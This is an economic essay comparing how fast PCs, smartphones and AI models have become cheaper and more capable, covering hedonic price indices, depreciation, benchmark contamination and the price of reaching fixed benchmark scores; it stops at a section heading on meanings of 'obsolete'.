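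The longest study of this kind, *Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers* (Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport, 2000), uses about 9,000 prices from 1976, the first year PCs were on the market, to 1999. It measures quality by processor speed, memory, disk capacity, brand and whether the PC had a CD drive. On its simplest index, the price of a desktop PC of a given quality fell about 1,660-fold in 23 years, or 27% a year (0.32 log points).

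That index assumes that a given percentage increase in speed or memory always raised the price by the same percentage. But from 1987 onwards, the effect of each feature on desktop prices changed in eleven out of twelve pairs of consecutive years. Berndt and his co-authors therefore also built two indices that let these effects change. One follows the price of the previous year's typical PC, and the other follows the price of a PC as good as the current year's typical one.

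| Period | Simplest index | Previous year's typical PC | Current year's typical PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1983 | −18% a year | −27% | −27% |
| 1983–1989 | −19% | −25% | −23% |
| 1989–1994 | −34% | −35% | −27% |
| 1994–1999 | −41% | −40% | −24% |

The first two indices show prices falling fastest in the late 1990s, when a PC of a given quality became about 40% cheaper each year. The third, calculated from the same prices, shows no acceleration. Whether PCs improved at an increasing rate therefore depends on the index used. Older specifications were losing value faster than newer ones, so the late-1990s peak is clear for people who already owned a PC but much less clear for people shopping for a new one.

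The figures for the 1970s need particular care because the 1976 sample has only ten models. The fastest ran at 4 megahertz, and none had a hard disk. The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time* (2025) questions whether the small machines sold before the IBM PC's release in August 1981 are comparable with later ones. Prices of early portable computers also followed a different pattern. Adjusted for quality, they fell by only about 8% a year from 1983 to 1989 on the simplest index, and by 32% a year in the late 1990s.

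The later slowdown is easiest to see in processors. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in most computers. Averaged over four performance measures, the cost of computation on a CPU fell by 36% a year from 2000 to 2005, 19% a year from 2005 to 2015, and only 3% a year after that.

Heat was a large part of the reason clock speeds stopped rising so quickly. Until about 2004, chipmakers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing the power it used. When they no longer could, higher clock speeds would have made chips too hot, so they put several processor cores on each chip instead. Extra cores help most with work that a program can split into parts.

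The size of the slowdown depends on which measures and chips are included. On one of the four measures, the cost of computation rose after 2015. Without that measure, the average fall after 2015 is about 9% a year. Coyle and Hampton also looked at graphics processors, which run most AI models. Their cost of computation fell by 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and by 17% a year from 2015 to 2022. An index that combines both kinds of chip falls by between 4% and 17% a year in the later period, depending on how much of the world's computing is assumed to have moved to graphics processors.

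*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018), by David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, questioned the earlier part of the slowdown. In the 2000s Intel largely stopped cutting the prices of its older chips when it released better ones. The official US index follows the same chips over time, so after this change it missed most of the improvement. Using a hedonic index, they estimated that the price of PC processors was still falling by more than 40% a year between 2009 and 2013. Coyle and Hampton found a much slower fall over a similar period, so the timing of the slowdown is uncertain. There is fairly strong evidence, though, that progress in CPUs had slowed by the late 2010s.

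### How fast computers lost value

Rapid improvement lowered the resale value of PCs. In *How Fast do Personal Computers Depreciate?*, Doms, Dunn and colleagues (2004) studied nearly 13,000 prices of used desktop PCs from 1985 to 2002, taken from dealers' price guides. The machines came from four large makers: Compaq, IBM, Dell and Packard Bell.

Their regression separates two reasons why a PC loses value. Better machines come out, which lowers the price of any given level of performance, and the model itself ages, which reduces its value further. In the table, the last two columns multiply to give the total, and all of these values exclude general inflation.

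| Age | Value left | Value left if only newer machines mattered | Value left if only age mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62.5% | 64.9% | 96.3% |
| 2 years | 33.5% | 42.1% | 79.6% |
| 3 years | 16.2% | 27.3% | 59.5% |
| 4 years | 7.4% | 17.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 years | 3.2% | 11.5% | 28.2% |

Newer machines caused 92% of a PC's loss in value in the first year and two-thirds of the loss over four years, measured in log points. Physical wear explains little of the rest. A mechanically sound PC still lost value once it could not run the latest software or lacked a feature that had become standard, such as a CD drive. The age column also includes discarded PCs, valued at zero. Among PCs still in use, age alone removed less than 1% of the value in the first year and 31% over four years. The adjustment for discarded PCs assumes an average life of five years, because little was known about when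 people got rid of them.

The total loss in a PC's value is more certain than the share caused by newer machines. The official US price index for PCs fell by 21.5% a year over the period, compared with 32.7% in the used-price data. When Doms and colleagues made their regression follow the official index, a four-year-old PC still kept 7.4% of its value, but newer machines accounted for only 42% of the loss. In every version they tried, a PC lost about half its remaining value each year.

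Another study of resale prices supports the view that wear hardly mattered. *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, by Geske, Ramey and Shapiro, found that computers lost value mostly because the cost of replacing them with equivalent machines fell. Age had a negligible effect after accounting for obsolescence.

PCs lost resale value faster than their owners replaced them. Industry estimates from around 2002, which Doms and his co-authors used to set their assumptions, suggest that businesses replaced PCs about every four years. By that age a PC had lost 93% of its value, yet it could do everything it had done when new and could still be useful to its owner. Its resale price was low because a buyer could get something much better for the same money.

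### Product lifetimes and "Internet time"

In the 1990s many managers believed that products were becoming obsolete faster. Bayus tested this belief on desktop PCs introduced between 1974 and 1992. He measured the time from each product's introduction to its withdrawal from the market at several levels, from whole technologies to individual models and the product lines of single firms.

The lifetimes of PC technologies and models had not become shorter, and firms had not systematically cut the lives of products in their own lines. But the mix of firms had changed. Manufacturers that had recently entered the industry tended to build PCs with technology already on the market, and their products had shorter lives than those of established firms. INFORMS's *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998), a summary by the study's publisher, adds that the large number of companies and models had given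 buyers a confusing amount of choice.

Crowding of this kind can easily look like acceleration. Suppose one firm sells PCs and replaces its model every two years. If twenty firms do the same on staggered dates, a new model appears about every five weeks. Someone who follows the whole market will feel that everything is ageing faster, even though each model still stays on sale for two years.

The study is a limited test of the wider belief. It measures how long companies sold each product, but people can keep using a PC for years after its maker stops selling it. Its data also end in 1992, before the fast price falls of the late 1990s. For most of the period it covers, quality-adjusted prices fell at a nearly constant rate by the simplest index from Berndt and colleagues, so there was little acceleration that could have shortened lifetimes.

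By the mid-1990s, people in the software industry were calling this belief "Internet time" and saying that a year on the internet lasted about three months. The main example was Netscape, which released its first web browser in late 1994 and put test versions of new ones online for anyone to download. Michael Cusumano of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Yoffie of Harvard Business School interviewed dozens of people at Netscape for *Competing on Internet Time* (1998), their study of the company's contest with Microsoft.

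They found that Netscape did have to develop products and change plans much faster than older software companies had. But they also concluded that speed was only part of what mattered, and that familiar advantages still counted, such as product quality, strong partners and customers who find it difficult or expensive to switch. Netscape lost its lead despite its speed, largely because Microsoft could build a comparable browser and include it free with Windows.

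Later browser releases suggest that competition had set much of the pace. Microsoft released version 4 of its Internet Explorer browser 13 months after version 3. Version 5 took another 18 months and version 6 took 29. By then Microsoft had almost the whole market, and version 7 did not appear until October 2006, more than five years later. Releases sped up again when rivals returned. Google launched its Chrome browser in 2008 and two years later began to release a new version every six weeks. Many of those versions made only small changes, so the rate of improvement did not necessarily rise as much as the rate of releases.

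### Mobile phones

Smartphones went through a similar period of rapid replacement. In *Getting Smart About Phones* (2019), Ana Aizcorbe, David Byrne and Daniel Sichel estimated that quality-adjusted phone prices fell by about 17% a year between 2010 and 2018. They combined a hedonic index for smartphones with a matched-model index for basic phones. The decline equals 0.19 log points a year, about a third of the rate for desktop PCs in the late 1990s.

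The phones' processors improved much faster than this at first. Apple advertised the processor in each of its 2011, 2012 and 2013 iPhones as up to twice as fast as the previous year's. If those claims are right, speed rose up to eightfold in three years. For the 2017, 2018 and 2019 models, Apple claimed gains of about 25%, 15% and 20%, which multiply to about 1.7 times in three years. Apple had the same reason to advertise the most flattering figure in both periods, so the drop in its claims is good evidence of a slowdown.

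Americans kept their phones for longer over time. The firm Recon Analytics estimated that they replaced their phones every 19 months in 2007 and every 22 months in 2010. Another firm, Kantar, put the interval for American smartphone owners at 20.5 months in 2013 and 22.7 months in 2016. The two firms used different methods, so their figures are not directly comparable. By 2023, the average phone that Americans traded in was about three and a half years old, according to the insurer Assurant.

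How people paid for phones also affected these figures. In the early 2010s most American networks sold a phone for a low price, often $199, with a two-year contract, and recovered the rest through the monthly bill. Customers who kept the phone after two years still paid the same bill, so they had little reason to delay replacing it. The large networks dropped this arrangement between 2013 and 2016. After that, people could see the full price of a phone and save money by keeping the old one. Phones were also getting more expensive, and Apple charged $999 for its leading model in 2017.

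Software support lengthened even more. Apple released its last update for the first iPhone in early 2010, less than three years after the phone went on sale. In 2011 Google and its partners promised 18 months of updates for new Android phones, if the hardware could run them. In October 2023 Google promised seven years of updates for its new Pixel phones, and Samsung followed a few months later. Slower improvement probably helped make these promises practical, because an old phone is easier to support when it resembles a new one. The promises also removed one reason to replace a phone that still worked.

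### A 1995 computer and a 2010 phone

The table uses the price indices to show how far a device had fallen behind one, two and four years after it was bought. It gives the price of a new device of the same quality as a share of the original price. The desktop PC figures use the simplest of the three indices above, and the phone figures assume the average fall of 17% every year.

| Time since purchase | Desktop PC bought in 1983 | Desktop PC bought in 1995 | Phone bought in 2010 |
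|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 97% | 58% | 83% |
| 2 years | 67% | 40% | 69% |
| 4 years | 35% | 10% | 47% |

The average desktop in the 1995 sample cost $2,150. In 1999, one of the same quality would have cost about $210, or 90% less. A phone that cost $600 in 2010 would have cost about $285 in 2014 for the same quality, or 53% less. The phone fell behind new models about as far in four years as the PC did in eighteen months.

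Some of these figures are less certain than others. On the index that follows the current year's typical PC, the 1995 buyer's machine lost less value, keeping 27% of its original price after four years. The phone index is an average over eight years and includes basic phones, so a smartphone may have aged faster in its first few years than the table shows. Even if quality-adjusted phone prices had fallen by 25% a year, the phone would have kept 32% of its value after four years, still more than the PC kept on either measure.

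A PC bought in 1983 aged more slowly than one bought in 1995. The 1983 PC lost almost nothing in its first year, and about as much as the phone over its first two years. The PC industry was seven years old in 1983 and nineteen in 1995, so PCs aged faster as the product became more established.

Between 1995 and 1999, the average clock speed of new desktops rose from 78 to 414 megahertz, average memory rose eightfold and average disk capacity fifteenfold, while the average price fell to $1,255. The 2010 iPhone 4 had half the memory of the 2014 iPhone 6 and, by Apple's claims, a tenth of its processor speed. Over four years, the phone's processor therefore fell at least as far behind newer models as the PC's clock speed did, although clock speed understates how much PC processors improved.

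The phone kept more of its value partly because people pay for its screen, camera, battery, radio and storage as well as its processor, and some of these improved slowly. The cheapest iPhone 6 had the same storage as the cheapest iPhone 4. Aizcorbe and her co-authors' index reflects the whole device. PC buyers in the late 1990s, by contrast, paid a lot for speed. In the data from Berndt and colleagues, a desktop that was 10% faster cost about 7% more.

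The average desktop sold in 1995 also became too limited to run the newest operating system sooner than the iPhone 4 did. Windows 98 required 16 megabytes of memory, nearly twice what that desktop had, so within three years many owners had to add memory or keep their old system. The iPhone 4 could run every new version of Apple's mobile operating system until September 2014, just over four years after its release, though the last version it supported ran slowly.

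### When ageing slowed

PCs and smartphones both aged quickly for a period and then more slowly, but the change came much sooner for smartphones. PCs aged faster for more than two decades before this slowed. In 2016 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that people who used to replace their PCs after about four years were now waiting five or six. Smartphones began to age more slowly within about ten years of the first iPhone. The ageing of web browsers slowed within five years and then sped up again. Two lasting slowdowns and one that reversed are too few to establish a rule, especially as PCs and phones share many components.

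Slower improvement is the most direct explanation for longer replacement intervals, since a worthwhile upgrade then takes longer to arrive. By Apple's claims, the iPhone's speed took one year to double in the early 2010s and almost four years by the end of the decade. But replacement intervals changed much less. In the early 2010s people kept their phones for almost two years, by which time a new one could be up to four times as fast. The two-year contract explains that interval better than processor speed does.

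Existing machines also became good enough for what people wanted to do with them. Microsoft's minimum memory for Windows rose from 4 megabytes in 1995 to one gigabyte for Windows 7 in 2009, a 256-fold increase in 14 years. Windows 10, released in 2015, had the same minimum. A PC from 2009 could therefore still run the latest version of Windows six years later, whereas many PCs from 1995 could not do so after three. Processors kept getting faster over those years, but ordinary programs no longer needed the extra speed.

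This second cause can lengthen working lives without the first. Even if machines keep improving at a high rate, people who have no use for the extra performance keep their old ones longer. Working lives can also shorten when a new use arrives that old machines cannot handle, as happened with video and the internet for the PCs of the mid-1990s. Working life therefore depends on demand as well as engineering, so a forecast based only on the rate of improvement can be too long or too short.

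A company can also end a product's life by stopping support for it. Windows 11, released in 2021, requires a security chip and a fairly recent processor, and many PCs that ran Windows 10 well do not meet those requirements. When Microsoft ended standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025, owners of those PCs had to pay or sign up for extended updates, change to another operating system, accept the security risk or buy a new PC.

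## Whether AI is getting cheaper and better faster than earlier technologies

To compare AI with PCs and phones, we need a measure of AI that means the same thing from year to year, and benchmark scores alone do not provide one. In Epoch AI's records, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35% in July 2023 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 87% two years later. The improvement is large, but scores are capped at 100%, and nobody can say whether it is larger or smaller than a fivefold rise in a PC's clock speed.

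Researchers have therefore estimated how quickly the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls, as economists have done for computers and phones. Their estimates run from 0.07 to more than 2.5 log points a year. By the highest estimates, AI is getting cheaper much faster than computers ever did, but by the lowest, it is getting cheaper more slowly than PCs did in the early 1990s.

### The cheapest way to reach a given score

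In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked how the lowest price of reaching a given score has changed since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. He compared different settings as well as different models, because a reasoning model costs more when it works on a question for longer. The lowest price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

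*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the study, also gives separate rates for different benchmarks and for newer and older achievements.

| Price measured | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 13-fold | 2.56 |
| Games of skill | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold | 2.0–2.2 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold | 2.8–2.9 |
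| A score that AI has just reached | 66% | 75-fold | 4.3 |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold | 1.5 |

The slowdown may occur because a company can briefly charge extra when its model is the only one to reach a score, but loses that premium once competitors catch up. The 13-fold average therefore depends on how many of the scores are new. If models stopped reaching new scores, the average would gradually fall towards the lower rate.

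The detailed data cover about three years, although the summary says that prices have fallen at this pace for five. Less detailed evidence extends the trend back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 fully available. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes the result as a three-year average, which is safer than claiming five.

In Roodman and Bye's main example, the price fell much faster than their average. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI released a model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, its GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year. That yearly rate is close to the 75-fold rate for new scores, which makes sense because models had first reached 75% only a few months before the example starts.

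Roodman and Bye call the first model o3, but the date is that of o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. OpenAI released the full o3 on 16 April 2025. The cost of 30 cents per question fits the full o3 better. At o3-mini's launch price of $4.40 per million tokens of output, 30 cents would buy about 68,000 tokens, which is a lot for one multiple-choice question, while at the full o3's launch price of $40 it would buy 7,500. If the cost belongs to the full o3, the price fell even faster, because the drop took about 15 months.

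According to the summary, AI's price is falling four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries, and 54 times faster than that of electricity in the century up to 1973. These figures make sense as ratios of log rates, but they cannot be ratios of the yearly multiples. Dividing AI's yearly multiple of 13 by 54 gives 0.24, which would mean that electricity became about four times as expensive every year.

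| Technology | AI's log rate divided by | Implied log points a year | Implied yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 0.64 | 47% |
| Computing | 6 | 0.43 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 0.14 | 13% |
| Electricity | 54 | 0.05 | 5% |

The implied rate for computing is well within the range Nordhaus found for the decades after 1945, and the rate for electricity is close to his 6% a year. "Times faster" therefore very probably means a ratio of log rates. On that reading, AI's price takes about three months to halve, while computing's took about 19 months.

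### Where the savings come from

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell somewhat more slowly, by about 5- to 10-fold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, then used a regression to estimate how this cost changed over time at a constant score. Their main results leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

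On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). On a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it fell 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate came from only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

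Gundlach and colleagues attribute the fall in prices to shrinking profit margins, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to cost. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, the difference is a rough measure of shrinking margins. Hardware contributes because the cost of a given amount of computing on AI chips falls by about 30% a year. The researchers attribute the rest to better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and model designs that need less computation per token.

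Their estimates imply the following yearly factors, which multiply to give the total.

| Source of the fall | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Algorithms contribute about the same amount on both benchmarks. Almost all of the difference between the totals comes from competition, which accounts for about a tenth of the fall on GPQA Diamond and more than a third on the mathematics test, measured in log points. The open-weight estimates behind this rough division have intervals from about 2 to 10 or 11, so competition could matter much more or not at all.

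How fast the price of AI falls also depends heavily on the score, so a single figure averages very different rates. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their results on GPQA Diamond, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

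### Prices across the whole market

The cheapest way to reach a score is only one offer among many. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index for the whole market in text and code models sold to software developers. He collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages, and combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of capability. The scale comes from the equation

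ln(s / (1 − s)) = a · (θ − d) + error

where s is a model's score on a benchmark as a proportion, θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Zhu set a to 1 and d to 0 for GPQA Diamond. Ignoring the error term, a model that scores 50% on it has a capability of 0, and one that scores 75% has a capability of 1.1. Because every model has one θ across all benchmarks, the scale can compare models that never took the same test.

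From January 2025 to July 2026, a matched-model index of these prices fell by only 0.07 log points a year, or 7%. A hedonic index, which holds capability constant, fell by 0.51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89 log points. Zhu's first estimates, published in August 2026, were higher, at 0.10 and 0.73 log points a year. He revised them in November because the August prices came from a different kind of source, and the switch made prices appear to fall sharply. Among 203 models priced in both July and August, the median change was zero.

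The hedonic index splits into two terms:

change in index = change in average log price − b · (change in average capability)

Here b measures how much price rises with capability at a given time. The average list price rose by 0.07 log points a year. Zhu valued the gain in average capability at 0.58 log points a year, so the price adjusted for capability fell by 0.51. Developers paid no less per token on average, but they could buy a more capable model for the money.

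The hedonic index fell in steps, when companies released new models. Half of the fall occurred in February and September 2025, as models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Models already on sale hardly changed price in those months, so the matched-model index missed most of the improvement. Intel's pricing caused the same problem for the official index of processor prices in the 2000s. Between January and July 2026, the hedonic index rose by 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28.

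Zhu also tried to calculate the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. One version of this index rose by 0.79 log points a year, another fell by 0.48, and every interval included zero. The token counts all came from summer 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to earlier months too. He withdrew his earlier claim that the price per task had not fallen, because the data cannot show whether it rose or fell.

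### Contaminated benchmarks

Both approaches rely on benchmark scores, which can overstate a model's ability if the questions were in its training data, because the model may remember the answers. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on the questions because an old benchmark has had more time to spread across the web.

Zhu looked for signs of contamination in the ten benchmarks that link the older and newer parts of his scale. Models from different years with the same overall capability should get similar scores on each benchmark, but on six of the nine benchmarks he could test, they didn't. That is consistent with contamination, but it could also reflect other differences between the models, such as the skills their developers concentrated on.

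He then rebuilt the scale without those six benchmarks. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the measured fall in price became smaller. The size of the change depends on how the index treats uncertainty about each model's capability.

| Treatment of uncertainty | Fall with all ten benchmarks (log points a year) | Fall without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated random draws of each model's capability (Zhu's planned method) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
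| Estimates adjusted for their likely error | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The rate can change even if the ranking stays the same, because the index depends on the distances between models, and two scales can rank models identically but space them differently. When Zhu treated the estimates as exact, removing the six benchmarks halved the price difference associated with a given difference in capability, so the improvement in models over the period was worth about half as much. Under his planned method, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

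Contamination would affect the Epoch AI study more directly. If a small, cheap model was trained on many of a benchmark's questions, the price of a high score will fall faster than the price of the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The price fell more slowly on games than on mathematics, which might be because the games were less contaminated. But AI companies have also worked hard on mathematics, which could also explain the difference, so it is only weak evidence of contamination.

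### Why the estimates differ

Prices fell by 2.56 log points a year in the Epoch AI study and by 0.51 in Zhu's planned index. The different periods they cover explain little of this gap. In Roodman and Bye's GPQA example, the price of a 75% score fell 725-fold, while Zhu's index fell by about half over almost exactly the same eighteen months. For the earlier years, Zhu cites an index by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025. That is 0.88 log points a year, also far below Epoch AI's rate.

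Another difference is that Epoch AI tracks the lowest price, while Zhu tracks the average. One company can offer a very cheap model without affecting the prices of hundreds of others, and a user who wants the lowest price needs only that model. In Zhu's data, the lowest price per token fell by 0.46 log points a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 0.84 among those that would have been in the top quarter at that date. So even the lowest prices fall much more slowly in Zhu's data than in Epoch AI's.

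Part of the remaining gap may come from the number of tokens a model needs. In log points,

change in cost per question = change in price per token + change in tokens per question

If a new model can reach an old score with a shorter answer, the cost per question falls faster than the price per token. But the number of tokens needed for a given score would have to fall more than fivefold every year to close the gap between 0.84 and 2.56 log points. Gundlach and colleagues point out that reasoning models instead produce much longer answers than their predecessors. Both can be true if reaching old scores takes fewer tokens while reaching the best scores takes more. Zhu's per-task figures cannot show whether this happened, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest option in Epoch AI's data.

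The level of performance probably matters too. Zhu's thresholds are easy to meet, since half of the models he could rate in January 2025 already passed the lower one. The Epoch AI study includes scores that only one or two models could reach at first, and the price of reaching those scores falls fastest. The study also measures each benchmark separately. A company can train a small model to do well on science questions without making it equally good at everything else, so the price of one skill can fall faster than the price of general capability.

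Zhu's index gives every listing the same weight, including those that few people use. He could adjust for this in 56 models, using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In 2025 the quality-adjusted price of these models fell by 1.94 log points a year when each counted equally. When popular models counted for more, it fell by 3.07 log points, or 21-fold, a year, which is faster than Epoch AI's average. The sample is small and comes from users who can switch models easily, but it suggests that the models people chose got cheaper much faster than the typical listing.

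The choice of price index greatly affects economic statistics. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on computing for AI grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. Using prices at fixed levels of performance and estimates of algorithmic progress to adjust for quality, they estimate that AI output grew by over 2,000% a year. If prices at constant quality had fallen by 40% a year, as in Zhu's index, the same growth in spending would mean output grew by about 300% a year.

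### AI against computers, by the same method

We can now compare AI with computers using similar methods for both. The table gives yearly falls in log points.

| Method | AI | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a fixed piece of work | 1.5 to 2.6 | 0.74 (computation, 1985–1995) |
| Hedonic index | 0.51 | 0.53 (desktop PCs, 1994–1999) |
| Matched-model index | 0.07 | 0.21 (PCs, 1989–1992) |

In the first row, the estimates from Epoch AI and from Gundlach and colleagues show AI getting cheaper at least twice as fast as computing did in Nordhaus's fastest decade. The hedonic index, however, shows AI getting cheaper at about the same rate as desktop PCs in the late 1990s, and matched models show it falling in price at a third of the rate of PCs a few years earlier. The claim that AI is getting cheaper faster than any earlier technology therefore depends on measuring the cheapest way to reach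 a given score.

None of these comparisons is exact. The hedonic figure for AI covers only eighteen months and could plausibly range from 0.34 to 0.89. The figure for PCs is from their fastest period on the simplest index, and a different index of the same prices gives only 0.27. Nordhaus measured the cost of computation on typical machines of each period, whereas the Epoch AI study searches for the cheapest option, which may account for some of AI's lead in the first row.

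A fair comparison should also use periods of similar length. The Epoch AI study averages about three years of AI prices, while its figure for electricity covers a century, and a long average hides short bursts of progress. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7.1 million in October 2007 to about $340,000 a year later, as laboratories moved to a new generation of machines. This 21-fold fall was faster than AI's average. By October 2010 the cost was about $29,000, an average fall of about sixfold a year over the three years.

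AI's 13-fold rate is still higher than that of DNA sequencing in its best three years, but in log points it is only about 1.4 times as fast, compared with four times in the long-run figures. The price of a two-year-old AI achievement falls 4.7-fold a year, more slowly than the cost of sequencing fell in those three years.

The comparison also depends on when each price series starts. The Epoch AI study tracks the price of each score from the moment a model first reaches it, when there may be only one, expensive way to do so. Most historical series do not track each new level of performance from its first appearance. A computer series that did would begin with the price of the world's most powerful machine and might also show a steep early fall. The 4.7-fold annual rate for older scores, or 1.5 log points a year, largely avoids this problem and is still about twice the rate in computing's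 fastest decade.

Three years of data can't show how long AI will keep getting cheaper this quickly. The rate could hold for decades, as it did for PCs, or costs could fall quickly for a while and then much more slowly, as they did for DNA sequencing.

### Prices below cost

Prices measure technical progress only if they follow costs. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr objected that investors have let AI companies run large losses, so some of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users. He thinks earlier technologies had less of this support, so the comparison may overstate AI's progress relative to theirs.

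A constant subsidy would not change how fast prices fall. If companies always charged half of what a model cost to run, prices would fall as fast as costs. Only a growing subsidy makes prices fall faster than costs, and it would have to grow very large to account for most of the decline. At Epoch AI's rate, prices fell about 2,200-fold in three years. If companies covered their costs at the start and those costs then fell fivefold a year, or 125-fold in total, by the end they would have to charge less than 6% of what it cost to run their models.

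Pricing decisions can greatly affect how fast prices fall over shorter periods. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% as American companies tried to keep customers who were moving to cheaper Chinese models. Luna is the cheap model in Roodman and Bye's example. If their figure uses the reduced price, the cut accounts for a factor of five, and without it the price would have fallen about 145-fold, or 28-fold a year instead of 80-fold.

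Open-weight models offer a partial check on whether subsidies explain the falling prices. A company that hosts someone else's model has less reason to sell at a loss, because its customers can easily switch to another host of the same model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond still fell about 4.6-fold a year when they included only open-weight models. Subsidies are therefore unlikely to explain most of the decline. But hosts do not pay to develop the models they run, so their prices leave out the cost of training. If developers spend more on training to make each answer cheaper, the full cost of AI falls more slowly than the price.

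### The rising cost of the best model

A fixed level of AI performance is getting cheaper, but the best available performance is getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In their example, the price of computation falls tenfold, but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much computation, so the best score costs ten times as much as before. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

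Some of the improvement in benchmark scores comes from spending more on each question. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast among the models that offered the best value. On the mathematics and software benchmarks, scores improved almost as fast at a constant cost as they did without that limit.

Someone who always uses the most capable AI model can end up paying more over time, even as the price of last year's abilities falls to almost nothing. PC buyers in the late 1990s did not have to choose between more power and a lower price, because the average new desktop became both more powerful and cheaper.

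The average price customers pay depends on which models they choose. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports prices from a service that connects software to many AI models. Its customers' average price per token rose by almost 20% in May 2026, stayed the same in June and fell by 13.6% in July, which left it slightly higher than in April. Quality-adjusted prices could still have fallen if customers moved to better models.

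The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that AI companies now make their models more capable largely by having them produce longer, more expensive outputs. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls rapidly afterwards, so an ability that is too expensive for most uses today may soon be affordable. Together, these trends mean that AI's best abilities reach ordinary users after a delay, which is shorter the faster that cost falls.

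### What would settle the disagreement

All the methods that adjust for quality show that a given level of capability has become cheaper per token over periods of a year or more, mainly because companies release better models at similar prices. For January 2025 to July 2026, the lowest of Zhu's central estimates is a fall of 0.34 log points a year. Versions of his index that start in 2024 fall more slowly, by 0.23 to 0.31 log points a year. Even 0.23 is a fall of 21% a year, which is faster than the 17% for phones in the 2010s and far faster than the long-run rate for electricity. However, the intervals for all these low estimates include no fall. Whether AI has become cheaper faster than computing or DNA sequencing did in their best years depends on the method.

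Better data could narrow the range. The most useful would be monthly records of how many tokens each model needs to complete the same tasks, which would show whether the gap between Zhu and Epoch AI comes from shorter answers. The tasks should include real work as well as exam questions, because someone who uses AI for a long project also pays for failed attempts and for people to check the results. These costs may fall more slowly than the price of a correct answer on a test.

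Sales records would show what customers pay after discounts and which models they use. Zhu had usage data for only 56 models, and adding it changed the estimated yearly price fall from 7-fold to 21-fold. With figures on what companies spend to run their models, researchers could separate technical progress from price cuts. To deal with contamination, they could write new questions, keep them private, and give them to old and new models at the same time.

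Comparing AI with older technologies requires better data on the older ones. Economists could apply Epoch AI's method to PCs by choosing a set of programs and finding, for each year since 1976, the cheapest machine that could run them at a given speed. Old price lists and speed tests contain much of the data they would need. If the price of that machine fell several times faster than the hedonic indices show, much of AI's apparent lead would come from the difference in how prices are measured.

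## What the short working life of AI systems shows

If AI is quickly getting cheaper and better, we would expect people to stop using old models soon. A model may be called "obsolete" when it is no longer the best, when it is no longer worth its price, when most of its users have left, or when its maker has withdrawn it. These can happen months or years apart, and some are better evidence than others of how fast AI is improving.

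### Four meanings of "obsolete"

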